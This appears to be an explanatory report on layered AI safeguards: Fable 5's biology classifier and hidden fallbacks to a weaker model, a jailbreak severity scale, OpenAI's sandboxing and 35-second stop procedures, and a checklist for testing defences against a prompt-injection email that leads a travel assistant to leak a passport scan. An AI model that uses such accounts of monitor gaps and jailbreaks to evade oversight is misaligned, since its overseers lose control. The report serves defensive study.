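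Other critics thought the safeguards were too strict. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had complained about blocked requests even before the new classifier made false alarms more common. Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models, and at first planned to send such requests to a weaker model without telling the user. The company cited the risks of faster AI development, but critics suspected it wanted to avoid helping competitors. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress.

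After a backlash, Anthropic agreed to make these blocks visible. Hidden blocks reveal less to attackers about where the boundary is, but an honest researcher would not know that a weaker model had done the work and might rely on a worse result.

### Narrowing the biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it had not yet trained a classifier that could reliably separate dangerous research from ordinary questions. The broad filter let Anthropic release the model for other uses while it worked on a better filter.

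Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the change that followed on 7 August. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on newly generated data. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and help doctors with more clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology or molecule design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

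The speed of the change is a good argument for building classifiers from written rules. However, Anthropic said only that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, and gave no miss rate. The 85% figure measures the benefit to users, not how much protection, if any, the company gave up for it.

Better classification cannot fully solve this problem, because the same experiment can serve a vaccine project or a weapons project, so Anthropic gives verified researchers separate access. This adds a layer of protection based on who is asking, but someone could steal or misuse a verified account.

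### Capability control as a separate goal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same trained values and habits but different limits on how much dangerous help a user can get. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat such limits, which they call capability control, as a separate goal from alignment.

Alignment aims to get a model to do what people want, which depends on context and on whose wishes count. Capability control sets a firm limit on what anyone can get from the system, however hard they try. A security professional with permission to test a network and a criminal without it may send identical requests. An aligned model will help the criminal if it accepts a false claim of permission, so alignment alone is not enough to prevent misuse.

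A company that treats alignment and capability control as separate goals also tests them differently. It can assess alignment by checking whether the model serves ordinary users well and behaves sensibly in situations that no rule covers. It has to assess capability control by attacking the system as hard as it can and recording the worst result it obtains. A model could do very well on one test and badly on the other.

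The goals are hard to keep apart in practice. A classifier that enforces a limit still has to distinguish harm from legitimate work, much the same judgement that alignment training tries to teach. Firm limits can also hinder users, as biologists using Fable 5 discovered. And a limit on dangerous abilities doesn't prevent the misuse of ordinary ones, such as cancelling a colleague's booking.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

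The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious Amazon's finding was, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, responded with a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. In the version Anthropic published, assessors score each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output substantially speeds up even experts |
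| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works almost at once |
| Discoverability | Months of specialist work, or known only to a trusted reporter | Anyone can find it online |

The total gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0, which is purely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it, for example because the developer has no quick fix or because the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

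Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's finding would presumably score CJS-0 as well because, on Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same things. The score is useful for deciding which reports need urgent attention, but it is a poor measure of how well a company's safeguards work. A classifier may fail at the task it was built for, and the failure will still score zero if a competitor's model offers the same help.

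The baseline also changes quickly, and one company's weak safeguards can make other companies' failures look less serious. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose refusals are easy to bypass, has since roughly matched Mythos 5 on some hacking tests. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that would have scored highly for capability gain in June might therefore score lower by the end of the year, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard system for scoring software vulnerabilities. The Forum's system grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes.

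A shared scale won't settle disputes if the developer alone assigns the score. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* draws on Gleave's experience leading FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. He and his co-authors write that the companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own deadlines for fixes, and don't guarantee they will act. They found that, of the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

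### Protection before a model is released

The classifiers around a public product cannot prevent harm that occurs while the developer is still training and testing the model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening its earlier safeguards. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a model evaluation. The other was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's risk framework.

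OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out layers for the whole life of a model:

- During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes.
- Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and closely monitors what they do.
- At public release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.
- If something goes wrong, it has procedures for responding and for disclosing the incident.

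According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trains models at the research stage without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

Cutting off the internet complements alignment training well because the two can fail for quite different reasons. The 35-second limit is harder to assess. An agent that makes one tool call a second could make 35 calls in that time, and the 35 seconds start only when a person or monitor gives the instruction, so the time needed to notice the problem is extra.

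OpenAI has also proposed a way to check whether such layers are enough together. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, since each new level of capability can bring behaviour that is hard to predict.

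### A checklist for judging a system

A firm that builds an agent can use the same idea on a smaller scale. It should start from a particular harm, such as the travel firm's assistant sending a passport scan to a stranger, and work through these questions:

1. **What does the firm rely on each layer to do?** The model's training should make it ignore most hostile instructions in emails. A reviewer should stop many of the harmful actions the model still attempts. The mail tool's rule should block the scan whatever the model and reviewer decide. If nobody can say what a layer is for, nobody can test it.
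2. **How does each layer perform alone?** The firm should test each one with the others switched off, using attackers who know how it works. It should test the code that acts on an alarm as well as the alarm. If a supplier won't switch off its filters, the firm can measure only the combined result.
3. **How do the layers perform together?** Testers should run the same attacks past every layer and record what each would have done, even when another has already blocked the attack.
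4. **What could make several layers fail at once?** The firm should check for a shared base model, shared training data, shared code and a shared administrator account.
5. **What do the layers cost harmless users?** The firm should count false alarms separately for each group of users, because a low average can hide a filter that makes the product useless for a few. It should also record the extra delay and expense, and whether a blocked user gets a weaker answer, a human decision or nothing.
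6. **Who responds when a layer fails?** Someone has to receive reports, judge their severity and have the authority to disable a tool. The firm also needs to know how to reach its model supplier and how quickly the supplier promises to act.

Suppose the travel firm sends its assistant 500 hostile test emails. The model attempts to send the scan in 15 cases. The reviewer is tested separately on all 500 harmful actions the emails ask for, and misses 50. If the two failed independently, about one or two attacks would get past both. If nine do, the reviewer misses 60% of the attacks that the model falls for, and the firm would underestimate its overall risk by using the reviewer's 10% miss rate.

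The mail tool's rule might then stop all nine. Zero leaks in 500 attempts would be a good result, but the true leak rate could still be about 0.6% for attacks like those in the test, and the result wouldn't establish a rate for other kinds. Sending forbidden calls straight to the mail tool would test its rule more thoroughly.

The firm can benchmark its supplier against FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which includes only defences that some developers already use in their products. A supplier that lacks one should be able to explain what it uses instead.

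The firm should also test its response to a failure. It can stage a leak using a dummy passport scan and time how long someone takes to notice, disable the mail tool and find out what else the assistant sent. After any repair, it should rerun the original attack, variations on it and a set of harmless requests.
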